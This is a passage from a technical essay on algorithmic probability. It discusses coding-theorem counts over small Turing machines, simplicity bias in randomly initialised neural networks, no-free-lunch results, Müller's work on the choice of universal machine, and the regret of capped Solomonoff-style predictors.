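They also fitted an exponential curve to the running times, which implied that only about $6 \times 10^{-173}$ of halting machines run for more than 500 steps. That can't be right, because there are fewer than $10^{14}$ machines in total, so such a share would mean there are none, but their own sample contained 50. The direct count is better evidence. It is reassuring for common strings but less so for the rarest, whose observed frequencies go down to about one in a billion, less than the share of machines that may be missing.

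Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, gave a computer-checked proof that the longest run of any five-state machine that halts is 47,176,870 steps, as people had suspected since 1989. An exact five-state count is therefore possible in principle. An exact six-state count looks hopeless by comparison. One six-state machine is known to halt only after far too many steps to simulate, and whether others halt is an open problem that Blanchard and colleagues believe is mathematically hard. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, which describes the coding theorem method, also puts the usual practical limit at five states.

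### Agreement between machines of different sizes

The ranking of strings changes little as the machines gain states. When Delahaye and Zenil went from three states to four, only 17 of the 128 strings that three-state machines print changed rank. Between four and five states, the rank correlation over 1,832 strings is 0.93, where 1 means identical order. No string's complexity, calculated from its frequency, changes by more than about 5 bits.

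Soler-Toscano and colleagues regard this stability as a real finding, because the four-state machines are a tiny fraction of the five-state ones. I think this argument understates how much the machines overlap in what they do.

If a five-state machine halts without entering one of its states, it does the same thing as some four-state machine, whatever its transition table contains for the unused state. The most frequent strings come largely from such short runs, so the counts over four-state and five-state machines are not independent tests.

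Comparing different kinds of machine is a better test. *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) compares small Turing machines with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update by the same local rule, and finds similar frequencies for four-bit strings. The paper also treats the fact that a string, its mirror image and its complement always fall into the same group as evidence. But for Turing machines this follows from the symmetry of the tables, since every machine that prints a string has a counterpart that prints its mirror image.

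None of these counts can test the coding theorem, which concerns universal machines. The five-state machines, run on a blank tape, can print only a finite number of strings. In the 500-step count, they fail to print two of the 4,096 12-bit strings and about half of the strings of 13 to 15 bits. The counts show that even very small machines favour simple outputs, but not how this bias develops for long strings.

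### Langdon's program spaces

Woodward, Evans and Dempster use counts of this kind as a premise in *A Syntactic Justification for Occam's razor*. They cite William Langdon's 1999 work on program spaces for a correlation between the complexity of a function and the number of programs that compute it. They group all programs up to a size limit by the function they compute, so x=x+1, x=1+x and x++ belong to one class. If every program is equally likely, the probability of a function is its class's share of all programs.

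Woodward and colleagues then assume that one function has a larger class than another exactly when it is simpler, where a function's complexity is the size of its smallest program. Dividing both class sizes by the total number of programs gives the functions' probabilities, so simpler functions are more probable. The proof consists only of this step, so the conclusion depends on the assumption. They acknowledge that they have not proved the assumption, but consider it reasonable because of Langdon's results.

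The assumption that simpler functions have more programs fails in some small spaces. Suppose the programs are expressions built from two inputs, x and y, and the operation NAND, which gives 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. Among expressions with at most two operations, only x itself computes the function x, while six compute the more complex function "x implies y", including x NAND (x NAND y) and x NAND (y NAND y).

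Unlike the earlier examples, these expressions have no unread part. On a monotone machine, every bit after the end of a short program is padding that can take any value, but here each additional operation takes part in the calculation. Woodward and colleagues instead attribute multiple programs for the same function to operations whose order or grouping doesn't matter, such as addition. These operations create duplicates for complex functions too, so whether the simplest functions have the most programs depends on the language and the size limit.

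### Maps from inputs to outputs

A uniform distribution over inputs can be put through any fixed map, whether or not the map is a universal machine. In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis proposed a bound for this general case, inspired by the coding theorem. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, give it in the form

$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x)+b}$$

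Here P(x) is the probability of the output x when the input is random, a and b are constants, and $\tilde K(x)$ is a computable substitute for K(x), usually based on a compression algorithm.

This follows from the list argument behind the coding theorem. If the map has a short description, so does each of its probable outputs, because an output can be identified by its position in a list of them. The bound would fail without this condition. For example, a map could send half of all inputs to one particular string of a million random digits, but a description of that map would have to contain those digits.

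The bound rules out complex outputs with a high probability but allows simple outputs with a low one. On a universal machine, padding guarantees that a simple output has many programs. An arbitrary map may have no padding, and may be unable to run the short program that would print the output. For example, a map that copies its input satisfies the bound, but 00000000 is exactly as probable as every other eight-bit string. The bound shows that if some outputs are much more probable than the rest, those outputs are simple relative to the map, but it does not by itself show that a map favours simple outputs.

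### Neural networks with random parameters

A neural network also defines a map of this kind, from its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units, to the function it computes. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported in 2018 that random parameters mostly produce simple functions, and argued that this helps to explain why large networks predict well on new data. Mingard and colleagues point out that the earlier researchers could hardly change the strength of this preference for simple functions, so some other property of the networks could have been responsible for their success.

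In their own experiments, the researchers could adjust the preference. The task is to learn a function that takes seven bits and returns one. There are 128 possible inputs, so a table of 128 bits describes each function, and there are $2^{128}$ functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The researchers measured each function's complexity by applying a version of Lempel–Ziv compression, which looks for repeated segments, to its table. The network has ten layers of 40 units, and its parameters come from a bell curve whose width they varied from 1 to 8. For each width, they drew 100 million sets of parameters and recorded the resulting functions.

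At width 1, the probability of a function falls roughly exponentially with its complexity. But the number of functions rises exponentially with complexity, and the two effects nearly cancel, so a random network's function is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. The machine with 32 programs showed the same balance on a small scale.

At width 8 the preference is weaker. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but most random networks compute complex functions because there are so many of them. The average probability is $2^{-128}$, so the simplest functions would have a probability of only about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. A hundred million samples are too few to measure that directly, so the estimate depends on extrapolation.

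They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. The width-1 networks made significantly fewer errors than the width-8 networks when the target function was simple, but both did poorly on very complex targets. For comparison, they also tested a learner that picks uniformly at random among all $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data. It did no better than chance. This learner has a uniform prior over outcomes, whereas choosing a network's parameters at random is closer to a uniform prior over programs.

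In another experiment, the learners had to discard every function whose complexity exceeded a cap. When the cap was below the target's complexity, they typically could not fit the training data. All of them did best when the cap equalled the target's complexity. Above that point, the random learner's error grew in proportion to the cap, while the error of the width-1 networks hardly changed. In this task, then, allowing complex functions barely increased the error of a learner with a sufficiently strong preference for simple ones.

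Nobody trains networks by sampling random parameters, but Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which training produced roughly the same distribution of functions as sampling parameters at random and keeping only the functions that fit the data. They find the same for their seven-bit task.

These experiments are a limited test of the counting claim. When the units use the tanh function, an S-shaped curve, the preference depends on the width of the bell curve. With ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0, the width makes hardly any difference. Treating all parameters alike therefore does not determine how strongly a network prefers simple functions. The network is also not a universal machine, since it can compute only functions of seven bits.

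The complexity measure is another source of uncertainty. A compressor that detects repetition assigns high complexity to the output of a good pseudo-random number generator, even if a short program produced it. According to Mingard and colleagues, other measures give similar results, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to Lempel–Ziv compression. This agreement does not show that any of the measures is close to K.

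The work appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025, with the preprint's title changed from a question to a statement. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting and possibly significant, but objects to treating the networks' prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's. Every computable predictor corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, so every such predictor prefers simplicity in some sense. In his view, the link to universal prediction adds nothing to the explanation, and it still has to be explained which data suit the networks' particular preference.

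The objection is strong against the claim that Solomonoff's theory explains why networks generalise, but weaker against the count itself. Mingard and colleagues did not base their complexity measure on the network's own probabilities, so the two could have been unrelated. The relationship between them is an empirical result about these networks, much as the agreement between frequencies and instruction counts is an empirical result about small Turing machines.

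## How much depends on the machine and on what is counted?

In the neural network experiments, a learner that gave all functions equal probability did no better than chance, while networks with random parameters could learn simple functions. A "uniform" prior is therefore not well defined until we specify which things get equal probability.

### Equal outcomes or equal programs

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, work out this contrast for classification, where a learner sees the correct labels of some items and has to guess the others. A function assigns one label to each item. Suppose there are three items, each labelled 0 or 1, and all eight possible functions are equally likely. Seeing that the first two items are labelled 1 rules out six functions. Of the two that remain, one labels the third item 0 and the other labels it 1,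 so both labels are equally likely.

The same happens with any number of items, because every combination of labels for the unseen items fits what the learner has seen. Every method therefore has an expected error rate of 1/2, or (k − 1)/k if there are k labels. This is a simple version of the no-free-lunch theorems. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, if all sequences of sky colours are equally likely, then even after a thousand years of blue skies, green is as likely as blue tomorrow.

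Lattimore and Hutter then replace the uniform distribution over functions with the normalised Solomonoff prior. They prove that if the learner has seen the labels of all but a fixed number of items, and there are enough items in total, some method has an expected error rate below 1/2.

The proof depends on the function that labels every item 1. A short program prints 1s forever, so this function keeps at least a fixed share of the probability however many items there are. If all the observed labels are 1, the method guesses 1 for the rest, which is wrong only if the labels change among the last few items. A program for such a function must contain information about where the change comes, so the combined probability of these functions shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. For all other observations, the method always guesses 0 or always guesses 1, whichever is better on average,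 so it does no worse than chance.

Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". They also doubt that even the best method would do well under the Solomonoff prior if the training items were badly chosen. Suppose the items are the sixteen 4-bit strings and the label is the first bit. A learner trained on the first eight strings in numerical order sees only the label 0. The simplest function that fits labels every string 0, which is wrong for the other eight.

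With randomly selected training items, they get a much stronger result for a learner that picks the simplest function that fits. If the training items are a small part of a large and easily described set, the error rate is at most about

$$\frac{2 \times \text{complexity of the true function in bits}}{\text{number of training items}}$$

With 100,000 training items out of a million, the bound for a function with a complexity of 1,000 bits is 2 percent. It holds for each function separately and does not require a prior over functions. It is not useful for a function with a complexity of a million bits, because the formula then gives a number above 1.

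Lattimore and Hutter admit that a preference for simplicity is a bias, but they call it universal because it favours no style of structured problem over another. One can reply that treating programs alike, rather than functions or outputs, is itself an assumption. On the machine with 32 programs, equal probabilities for all 16 outputs would require a probability of 1/144 for each of the nine programs that print 0000, and 1/16 for the only program that prints 0001. We therefore cannot treat both the programs and the outputs alike, and the rule of treating all possibilities alike gives no basis for choosing between them.

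Sterkenburg regards even the restriction to computable processes as an assumption of this kind. To call this class universal, one has to believe that only computably generated sequences occur, which he finds hard to evaluate. Lattimore and Hutter answer a related worry by saying that problems without structure are no more interesting than predicting coin flips. This is a good practical reason to concentrate on structured problems, but it isn't evidence that the world contains them.

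Their claim that no style of structure has an advantage also depends on the machine, since the machine determines which structures have short programs.

### A machine with a favourite string

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller builds a universal machine that gives an arbitrary string a high probability. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, its shortest program on an ordinary universal machine U almost certainly has about a million bits, so its probability is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine V prints s if its first input bit is 0, and runs U on the remaining input if the first bit is 1. V is universal because it can do everything U does with one extra bit of input, but on V, s has a one-bit program and a probability above 1/2.

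This is consistent with the invariance theorem. The interpreter for U on V is the single bit 1, so $K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + 1$ for every x. An interpreter for V on U has to contain s, so the constant in the other direction is about a million bits. The theorem sets no limit on this constant.

V predicts almost as well as U, with a total loss at most one bit greater. It starts with half its weight on s, but if the data differ from s, that weight drops to zero at the first mismatched bit, and V then predicts exactly as U does.

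Other machines do more damage. Suppose a machine W runs U only if its input begins with a particular password of 1,000 bits. At the first wrong bit it gives up on the password and copies all later input to the output. Random input almost never contains the password, so for data x of N bits

$$M_W(x) = 2^{-1000}\,M_U(x) + (1-2^{-1000})\,2^{-N}$$

W is universal too, but at first its prior is almost the same as fair coin flips. Suppose the data come from a deterministic program of 100 bits on U, so $M_U(x)$ is about $2^{-100}$. After N bits, the first term is about $2^{-1100}$ and the second is about $2^{-N}$. After 1,000 bits, the odds are still $2^{100}$ to 1 in favour of coin flips, and the predictor gives the next bit a probability very close to 1/2. Its predictions start to reflect the pattern only after about 1,100 bits, and before then they are hardly better than those of the uniform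 distribution over outputs.

The length of the password limits W's extra loss compared with U to 1,000 bits on any data. This is at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million bits of data, but the limit is no help over a thousand bits, because giving every bit a probability of 1/2 also loses only 1,000 bits, without learning anything.

The invariance theorem also gives little help in comparing two short outcomes. Suppose their shortest programs on one machine are 30 and 50 bits long, and the interpreters between that machine and another are 100 bits long in each direction. The second outcome may then be the simpler one on the other machine.

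According to *Law without law* (2017), algorithmic information theorists usually cite the invariance inequalities to justify fixing an arbitrary universal machine. This is reasonable for long data, but for short data one needs some reason to prefer one machine to another. Lattimore and Hutter put the constants in their error bound at around 100 to 500, and expect the quirks of the machine to disappear once there are more than 1,000 items. Both estimates assume a "natural" machine, a term Lattimore and Hutter don't define.

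### Müller's search for a natural machine

Müller tried to make the idea of a natural machine precise. He started from the observation that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. V can imitate U after reading one bit, but U needs about a million bits to imitate V. If one could turn this difference into weights for the machines, the probability of a string could be a weighted average over all universal machines, with very little weight on V.

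Müller gets the weights from a random walk between universal machines. After reading one bit, a machine treats the rest of the input as some machine, possibly a different one, would treat its whole input. After reading a 1, for example, V behaves exactly like U. For any universal machine, at least one of the two possible bits leads to a machine that is still universal. The walk starts at some universal machine and picks a bit at each step. If both bits lead to universal machines, it picks by a coin flip, and otherwise it picks the bit that leads to one. He hoped that in the long run the walk would spend a fixed share of its time at each machine, wherever it started, and these shares would be the weights.

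But he proved that no such shares exist. His proof uses an infinite series of machines $C_1, C_2, C_3, \ldots$, in which $C_i$ reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into $C_{i+1}$. All these machines are universal, because each can still reach an ordinary one. The chance of leaving the series at $C_i$ is only $2^{-i}$, so the chance of never leaving it is

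$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots \approx 0.289$$

A walk that reaches $C_1$ therefore has at least a 28.9 percent chance of moving along the series forever. This is enough to make every machine's long-run share zero. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

The walk does converge for some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, a certain bit pattern in the input resets every machine in the set to the same reference machine. But someone has to choose the pattern and the reference machine, and other choices give different weights.

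His second argument explains why no smaller set can be the natural one. Any computable rule that exchanges the names of strings one for one can be applied to the output of every machine in a set. The new machines imitate one another exactly as easily as the old ones did, so if the old set has stable weights, the new one does too, but with the probabilities moved to different strings. The set of all universal machines stays the same under every such renaming, so all strings would need the same probability, which is impossible because there are infinitely many strings.

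Müller illustrates the point with a box of gas. A string can describe the state of the gas by listing the particles' positions before their velocities, or the reverse. A computable renaming turns one format into the other, and the complexity of the same state can depend on the format.

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. His theorems cover only the random walk. The wider conclusion rests on a symmetry argument, which applies to any criterion that treats a machine and its renamed version alike. One could avoid the argument with a criterion that treats them differently, such as the size of the machine's transition table under a fixed convention for reading its output. But someone would then have to justify the convention, and Müller points out that there are several inequivalent ways to read the result from a Turing machine's tape.

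### Fair coins and biased coins

The choice of machine also affects the role of the uniform measure. Wood and colleagues proved that every mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures is a Solomonoff prior. In the proof, they showed how to build a machine for any weights that are positive, add up to at most 1, and can be approximated from below by a program.

Each weight can be written as a sum of powers of 1/2. For example, 3/8 is 1/4 + 1/8, so a model with weight 3/8 gets one codeword of two bits and another of three bits. Because the weights add up to at most 1, we can choose a prefix-free set of such codewords for all the models. The machine reads a codeword and then runs the corresponding model on the rest of the input. When the input is fair coin flips, every model has exactly the chosen weight. Some universal machine therefore gives a weight of 3/8 to a model that takes a million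 bits to describe on U.

Some machine also produces M from biased coin flips, and *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, an earlier paper by Sterkenburg, proves a stronger result for universal machines. Suppose the input comes from a coin that lands on 1 with probability 3/4. The set of priors obtained from all universal machines with this coin is exactly the set obtained with a fair coin. This holds even though the biased coin neither gives equally long programs equal probability nor generally favours shorter ones. The string 111 has probability 27/64, while 000 has probability 1/64 and the one-bit string 0 has probability 1/4.

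As before, the input can follow any computable distribution that gives no single sequence positive probability. The distribution must now also give positive probability to every code that a universal machine uses for another machine. A distribution that gives every finite string positive probability meets this second condition for all universal machines.

To prove it, Sterkenburg first writes the prior as a mixture in which each machine's weight is the probability of its code under the first distribution. He then constructs new codes that have the same total probabilities under the second distribution. He must also show that the machine with the new codes is still universal, which is not obvious. Wood and colleagues overlooked this step in the case of fair coin flips, and Sterkenburg's method also repairs their proof.

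On any single machine, the coin makes a large difference. The machine with 32 programs prints 0000 with probability 9/32, or 28 percent, if the coin is fair. With the biased coin, the probability is

$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac34\cdot\left(\tfrac14\right)^4 = \tfrac{67}{1024}$$

or about 6.5 percent, while 1111 rises to 42 percent. For universal machines, the theorem shows that a change of machine can exactly compensate for a change of coin.

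This weakens Solomonoff's case for the uniform measure. In 1964 he justified equal probabilities for input sequences of the same length by saying that "we have no a priori reason to prefer one rather than the other". He also appealed to Occam's razor. Sterkenburg points out that both arguments rely on strings of equal length being equally probable and shorter strings always being more probable than longer ones, which is true only of the uniform measure. If biased coins lead to the same priors, this feature belongs only to one way of constructing them. Sterkenburg calls the choice of the uniform measure "only circumstantial".

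The priors still favour simple outcomes, whichever coin one used to construct them. Every prior in the set dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it gives each string $x$ a probability of at least a fixed fraction of $2^{-K(x)}$. The size of the model class is enough to ensure this. But the fraction can be extremely small, as the machine with the password shows.

### Outcomes and hypotheses

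The results so far concern the probabilities of outcomes, which do not settle how much weight each hypothesis has, because different weights can give the same probabilities. For example, one hypothesis could be that all bits are 0, a second that all bits are 1, and a third that a fair coin flipped once at the start decides between these two sequences. Weights of 1/3 each lead to the same predictions as weights of 1/2 for the first two hypotheses and 0 for the third. No data could distinguish these two priors, even though only the prior with equal weights gives the third hypothesis any chance of being true.

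Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, an online essay, derives the weight of a hypothesis directly from random code. A hypothesis ν is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Several monotone machines T can produce the same semimeasure, so Lang adds up the weights of their codes ⟨T⟩:

$$w(\nu) = \sum_{T:\,\lambda_T=\nu} 2^{-\ell(\langle T\rangle)}$$

This is the chance that random code begins with an encoding of ν, in whatever form. M is already a weighted sum over machines, and grouping those that produce the same semimeasure turns it into a weighted sum over hypotheses:

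$$M(x) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$$

The equality is exact, since every machine belongs to exactly one group.

The more usual weight is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the index of $\nu$ in some computable list of all the semimeasures. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states dominance with this weight, as $M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\nu(x)$. A mixture with these weights agrees with $M$ up to a constant factor.

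The weights themselves can be very different. A hypothesis can have a large w(ν) because one of its codes is short, or because it has exponentially many long codes. Lang suggests that the second might be true of a physical theory that can be written in many different coordinate systems.

By the coding theorem, an outcome with many long programs also has a short one, but the proof relies on finding the outcome's programs by running all programs. Doing the same for a hypothesis would require checking whether two programs give the same probability to every string. This takes infinitely many comparisons, and by Rice's theorem no general procedure can answer such questions about what programs compute. Without knowing which programs express the same hypothesis, one can't add up their weights. Lang concludes that the coding theorem probably fails for hypotheses, though he leaves open that a different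 proof might work.

For the same reason, w(ν) is probably not lower semicomputable. Raising a lower bound on it requires confirming that another machine produces ν, and there seems to be no method for doing so.

The weights also depend much more strongly on the universal machine. Lang credits Cole Wyeth with the argument for this. Suppose a universal machine U is modified so that it runs a hypothesis only if its code appears twice in a row. A code of 100 bits then takes up 200, and its weight falls from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-200}$. The weight of a code of 1,000 bits falls from $2^{-1000}$ to $2^{-2000}$. No constant factor relates the old weights to the new ones, because the ratio between them grows without limit as the codes get longer.

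The change affects outcomes differently from hypotheses because the modified machine can imitate U. If its input begins with the doubled code for U, each hypothesis after that needs its code only once. This prefix adds the same length for every outcome. Imitating U does not increase w(ν), however, because the first code on the tape is then the code for U, and U with random input is itself a hypothesis, the mixture M. The probability of these inputs therefore counts towards M instead of ν.

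The usual weights are lower semicomputable, and changing the machine changes them by at most a constant factor. Up to a constant factor, they are also at least as large as any other lower semicomputable weights, which Hutter has presented as a form of optimality. For these reasons Lang considers them the better basis for further theory. His own weights have the advantage of requiring only one machine and reproducing M exactly. Sterkenburg calls the optimality "meaningless", because one can rewrite any universal mixture so that its weights have the same property. As in the example with three hypotheses, some hypotheses are mixtures of others, so one can move weight between a mixture and its components without changing the probability of any outcome.

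Nate Soares had earlier proposed a similar measure for functions, which he called alt-complexity. For example, quicksort and bubblesort are different programs, but they compute the same function, since both return the sorted list. The ordinary complexity of a function f is the length of its shortest program. Its alt-complexity takes all its programs into account:

$$-\log_2 \sum_{p\ \text{computes}\ f} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

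The complexity of a function defined by summing the weights of all programs that compute it cannot exceed the function's ordinary complexity, because the sum includes the shortest program. Many commenters on Soares's post claimed that the two complexities differ by at most a constant. Lang thinks they were wrong, because the coding theorem covers programs that print a given string, and its proof does not extend to programs that compute a given function.

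Wyeth has suggested a way to reconcile the two kinds of weight. It uses a computable list in which every lower semicomputable semimeasure appears exactly once, so that no hypothesis can gain weight from having many codes. Such lists, called Friedberg numberings, exist for the partial computable functions. Wyeth's unverified guess is that one also exists for the lower semicomputable semimeasures. If it does, a suitable universal machine would give each hypothesis ν a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$ up to a constant factor, with K(ν) based on that list.

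## What does a predictor lose by bounding the complexity of its models?

By dominance, the mixture's regret against a model μ with weight w, meaning its extra loss from not using μ from the start, is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. This holds for strings of any length, whether or not μ generated them. Because the bound does not grow with the data, the average extra loss per prediction shrinks towards zero.

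### The cost of a model inside the class

If each model μ has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the regret is at most $K(\mu)$ bits. For example, if a 100-bit program prints an infinite sequence, M's total loss on that sequence is at most 100 bits.

Suppose programs have at most L bits and all have the same weight. There are $2^{L+1}-1$ such strings, counting the empty one, so each has weight slightly more than $2^{-(L+1)}$, and the regret is at most L + 1 bits. With L = 1,000, the regret bound for the 100-bit program is 1,001 bits, about ten times the bound for M.

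This calculation ignores padding. A program of ℓ bits has $2^{L-\ell+1}-1$ padded versions within the cap, including itself, and all of them make the same predictions. Their weights add up, so the regret is at most

$$\log_2 \frac{2^{L+1}-1}{2^{L-\ell+1}-1} \;\approx\; \ell$$

For the 100-bit program, the limit is 100 bits to hundreds of decimal places. If a program is ten bits shorter than the cap, the limit exceeds its length ℓ by less than a thousandth of a bit. The limit reaches L + 1 bits only for a program that fills the cap. The saving requires a machine that ignores unread bits, so it does not extend to languages such as the NAND expressions, which have no padding.

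The two mixtures can differ only slightly on data that some program under the cap reproduces. As L grows, the share of L-bit programs that fit x rises to M(x), as Hutter (2007) also notes in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. M's total loss is therefore never larger than the capped mixture's, provided the capped predictions are not rescaled.

The capped mixture cannot do much worse than the uncapped one if the cap allows the shortest program for x. The extra loss is at most the error term in the coding theorem. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* gives this term as a constant number of bits for programs that halt, but it can be larger when x is the beginning of a longer sequence.

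### From regret to prediction errors

Regret also limits how far the predicted probabilities can be from the true ones. Suppose μ generates the data. At step t, take the difference between the mixture's probability and μ's probability for each possible next symbol, square these differences and add them to get $s_t$. Solomonoff's bound limits the expected total over all steps. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, gives it as

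$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}[s_t] \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w} \;=\; K(\mu)\ln 2$$

where the last step uses the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The proof compares $s_t$ with the mixture's expected extra log loss at step t, measured with natural logarithms, which is at least as large. These extra losses add up to the expected regret, and dominance limits that.

If there are only two symbols and the predictions add up to 1, the errors for 0 and 1 are the same size, so the squared errors in the probability of a 1 add up to at most half the bound, or about 0.35 K(μ). If K(μ) is 100 bits, the total is at most 35. An error greater than 0.1 adds at least 0.01, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,500, even over an infinite sequence.

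Solomonoff's bound implies that the predictor will accept a fixed losing bet on a fair coin only finitely many times. In the discussion of the online essay *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, one participant proposed a bet on every flip in which the predictor would win 1 point for heads and lose 1.000001 points for tails. The participant suspected that it would accept infinitely often. But it would accept only when its probability of heads was too high by more than about $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$. If the fair coin has a complexity of 20 bits, the bound allows about $10^{14}$ such errors in expectation. Another participant noted that the predictor could keep accepting bad bets only if the penalty for tails kept shrinking towards 1.

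On a deterministic sequence, M incurs a log loss of at least one bit whenever it gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, M's total loss is at most 100 bits, so this can happen at most 100 times. According to Hutter, a counting argument shows that for most processes μ, no predictor can avoid making a number of errors proportional to K(μ).

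A bound on total errors does not show when they will occur. Hutter gives the example of a sequence that repeats one picture with a complexity of a million bits. The total bound allows about a million errors. A second bound limits future errors by the complexity of the process given the data so far. After the first picture, it allows only a small constant number of errors, so M has to learn the picture only once. If the class contains only deterministic programs of at most 500,000 bits, none of them can print even the first picture, and the predictor runs out of models before the first repetition.

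### When the process is outside the class

Capping the order of Markov models can lead to large losses even when the data are very simple. Suppose the sequence is 0001 repeated forever. A Markov model of order 2 predicts from only the last two bits. After 01 or 10, the next bit is always 0. But after 00, it is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the model's best option is to give each a probability of 1/2. This happens twice in every four symbols, so the model loses 2 bits per repetition, or about 500 bits after 1,000 symbols.

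A model of order 3 can distinguish all four positions in the pattern, since 000 is always followed by 1, and 001, 010 and 100 are always followed by 0. It still has to learn these probabilities. Under Laplace's rule, if a context has occurred n times and a 1 has followed it $n_1$ times, the probability that the next bit is 1 is $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$. With this rule, and a probability of 1/2 for the first few bits, the total losses are as follows.

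| Symbols seen | Loss with order 2, in bits | Loss with order 3, in bits | Loss of a fair coin, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64 | 22 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 522 | 35 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,030 | 48 | 10,000 |

With ten times as much data, the order-3 predictor's loss grows by 13 bits, while the order-2 predictor's loss grows almost tenfold. The regret bound still holds for order 2, because it compares the mixture only with models in the class, and even the best of these loses 2 bits in every four symbols. Leaving out the true process can therefore add a loss proportional to N, whereas including it adds at most a constant.

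A cap on program length can leave the predictor with no model that fits the data. Suppose the class contains only deterministic programs of at most 500 bits, and the data are 1,000 fair coin flips. There are fewer than $2^{501}$ such programs, and each prints at most one string of 1,000 bits. Each string has probability $2^{-1000}$, so the chance that some program matches all the flips is below $2^{-499}$.

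The predictor usually runs out of matching programs soon after 500 flips. The chance that any program matches the first 520 is below $2^{-19}$, or about one in half a million. Until the programs run out, the predictions can be good, because the programs that copy their input to the output are evenly divided between predicting 0 and 1. After that, every program has zero weight and Bayes' rule gives no prediction.

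*More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* describes a general problem with restricted versions of Solomonoff induction. Only programs that reproduce the data exactly keep any weight, and a restricted class may contain no such program when there is a lot of data. People avoid the problem by ignoring most of the data and accepting models that are sometimes wrong.

A bounded class can still include probabilistic models. Suppose the code for a fair-coin model is 20 bits long and the model has weight $2^{-20}$ in a mixture. The code doesn't contain the flips, so its length stays the same as the data grow. On 1,000 flips, the model's log loss is 1,000 bits and the mixture's is at most 1,020 bits.

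Without a cap on model complexity, it makes little difference whether the models are deterministic or probabilistic. For example, a 20-bit copying instruction followed by the results of 1,000 coin flips is a deterministic program of 1,020 bits, and M includes one such program for every possible sequence of results. A 500-bit cap excludes all of these programs if it applies to the whole program, but none if it applies only to the instruction.

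### When a cap does no harm

If the cap L on program length grows with the data, some program can always fit them. An instruction of c bits that copies the rest of the program to the output gives every N-bit string a program of N + c bits, so a cap of N + c is enough. To predict the next bit as well, L must be at least N + c + 1, because otherwise the copying programs may have no bit left to output.

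Such a cap does not change the probabilities given by the toy machine from the introduction, which writes 0s, stops after 01 or copies. Its copying instruction has two bits, so no minimal program for a string of N bits is longer than N + 2 bits, and the cap therefore removes nothing.

On a universal machine the agreement is only approximate, because some programs read more bits than they write. For example, a program that reads two input bits for every output bit and ignores the second of each pair needs about 2N bits of input to write N bits, so M includes it but a cap of N + c excludes it. The shortest program for each string of N bits is still within the cap, so the capped mixture's total loss exceeds M's by at most the error term in the coding theorem. That term is a constant for most strings and grows roughly with $\log_2 N$ for the rest.

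This limits the difference in total loss, but individual predictions can still differ widely. If a ten-bit difference came entirely from one prediction, the capped mixture would give that bit about a thousandth of the probability M gives it. A cap is harmless only up to a certain amount of data. With a cap of a million bits, each history of up to almost a million observations has a program in the class that fits it, but a longer random sequence can rule out every deterministic program in the class.

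### When a cap helps

Restricting the class reduces regret if the restriction is correct. If we know that the data come from one of 16 processes, weighting them equally limits the regret to 4 bits. M may lose hundreds of bits before it identifies the same process, because its regret bound depends on the length of the process's description.

Knowing only a maximum program length helps much less. Suppose there are $2^{1000}$ possible processes, numbered in a simple way. Equal weights correspond to 1,000 bits per process. A program that contains the process's number must also mark where that number ends, for example by giving its length first. By Hutter's bound on the complexity of whole numbers, this adds at most about 20 bits, plus a constant.

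A cap also gives one guarantee for every process in the class. With a cap of 100 bits, the penalty for any program in the class is at most 101 bits, and the predictor's total squared error is at most 35. We know both limits before seeing any data. Without a cap, each program has its own finite limit, but no single limit holds for all of them, so we cannot say in advance how much data will be enough.

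The same difference appears in classification. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, use a bound that holds for all classifiers at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$e(c) \;\le\; \hat e(c) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(c)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

Here e(c) is the classifier's error rate on new examples, ê(c) is its error rate on the m training examples, and P(c) is its prior weight. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and equal weights on $2^{101}$ classifiers, the last term is about 6 percentage points for every classifier. In an unbounded class, some classifiers have a weight of $2^{-10000}$, and the term is 59 percentage points for them, which is too large to be useful.

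### Mixing over nested classes

A predictor can mix over many caps instead of fixing one. Suppose each class contains the one before it, as Markov models of order 3 include those of order 2. If the mixture for class $k$ has weight $v_k$, then, again by dominance, the combined predictor loses at most $\log_2(1/v_k)$ bits more than that mixture alone.

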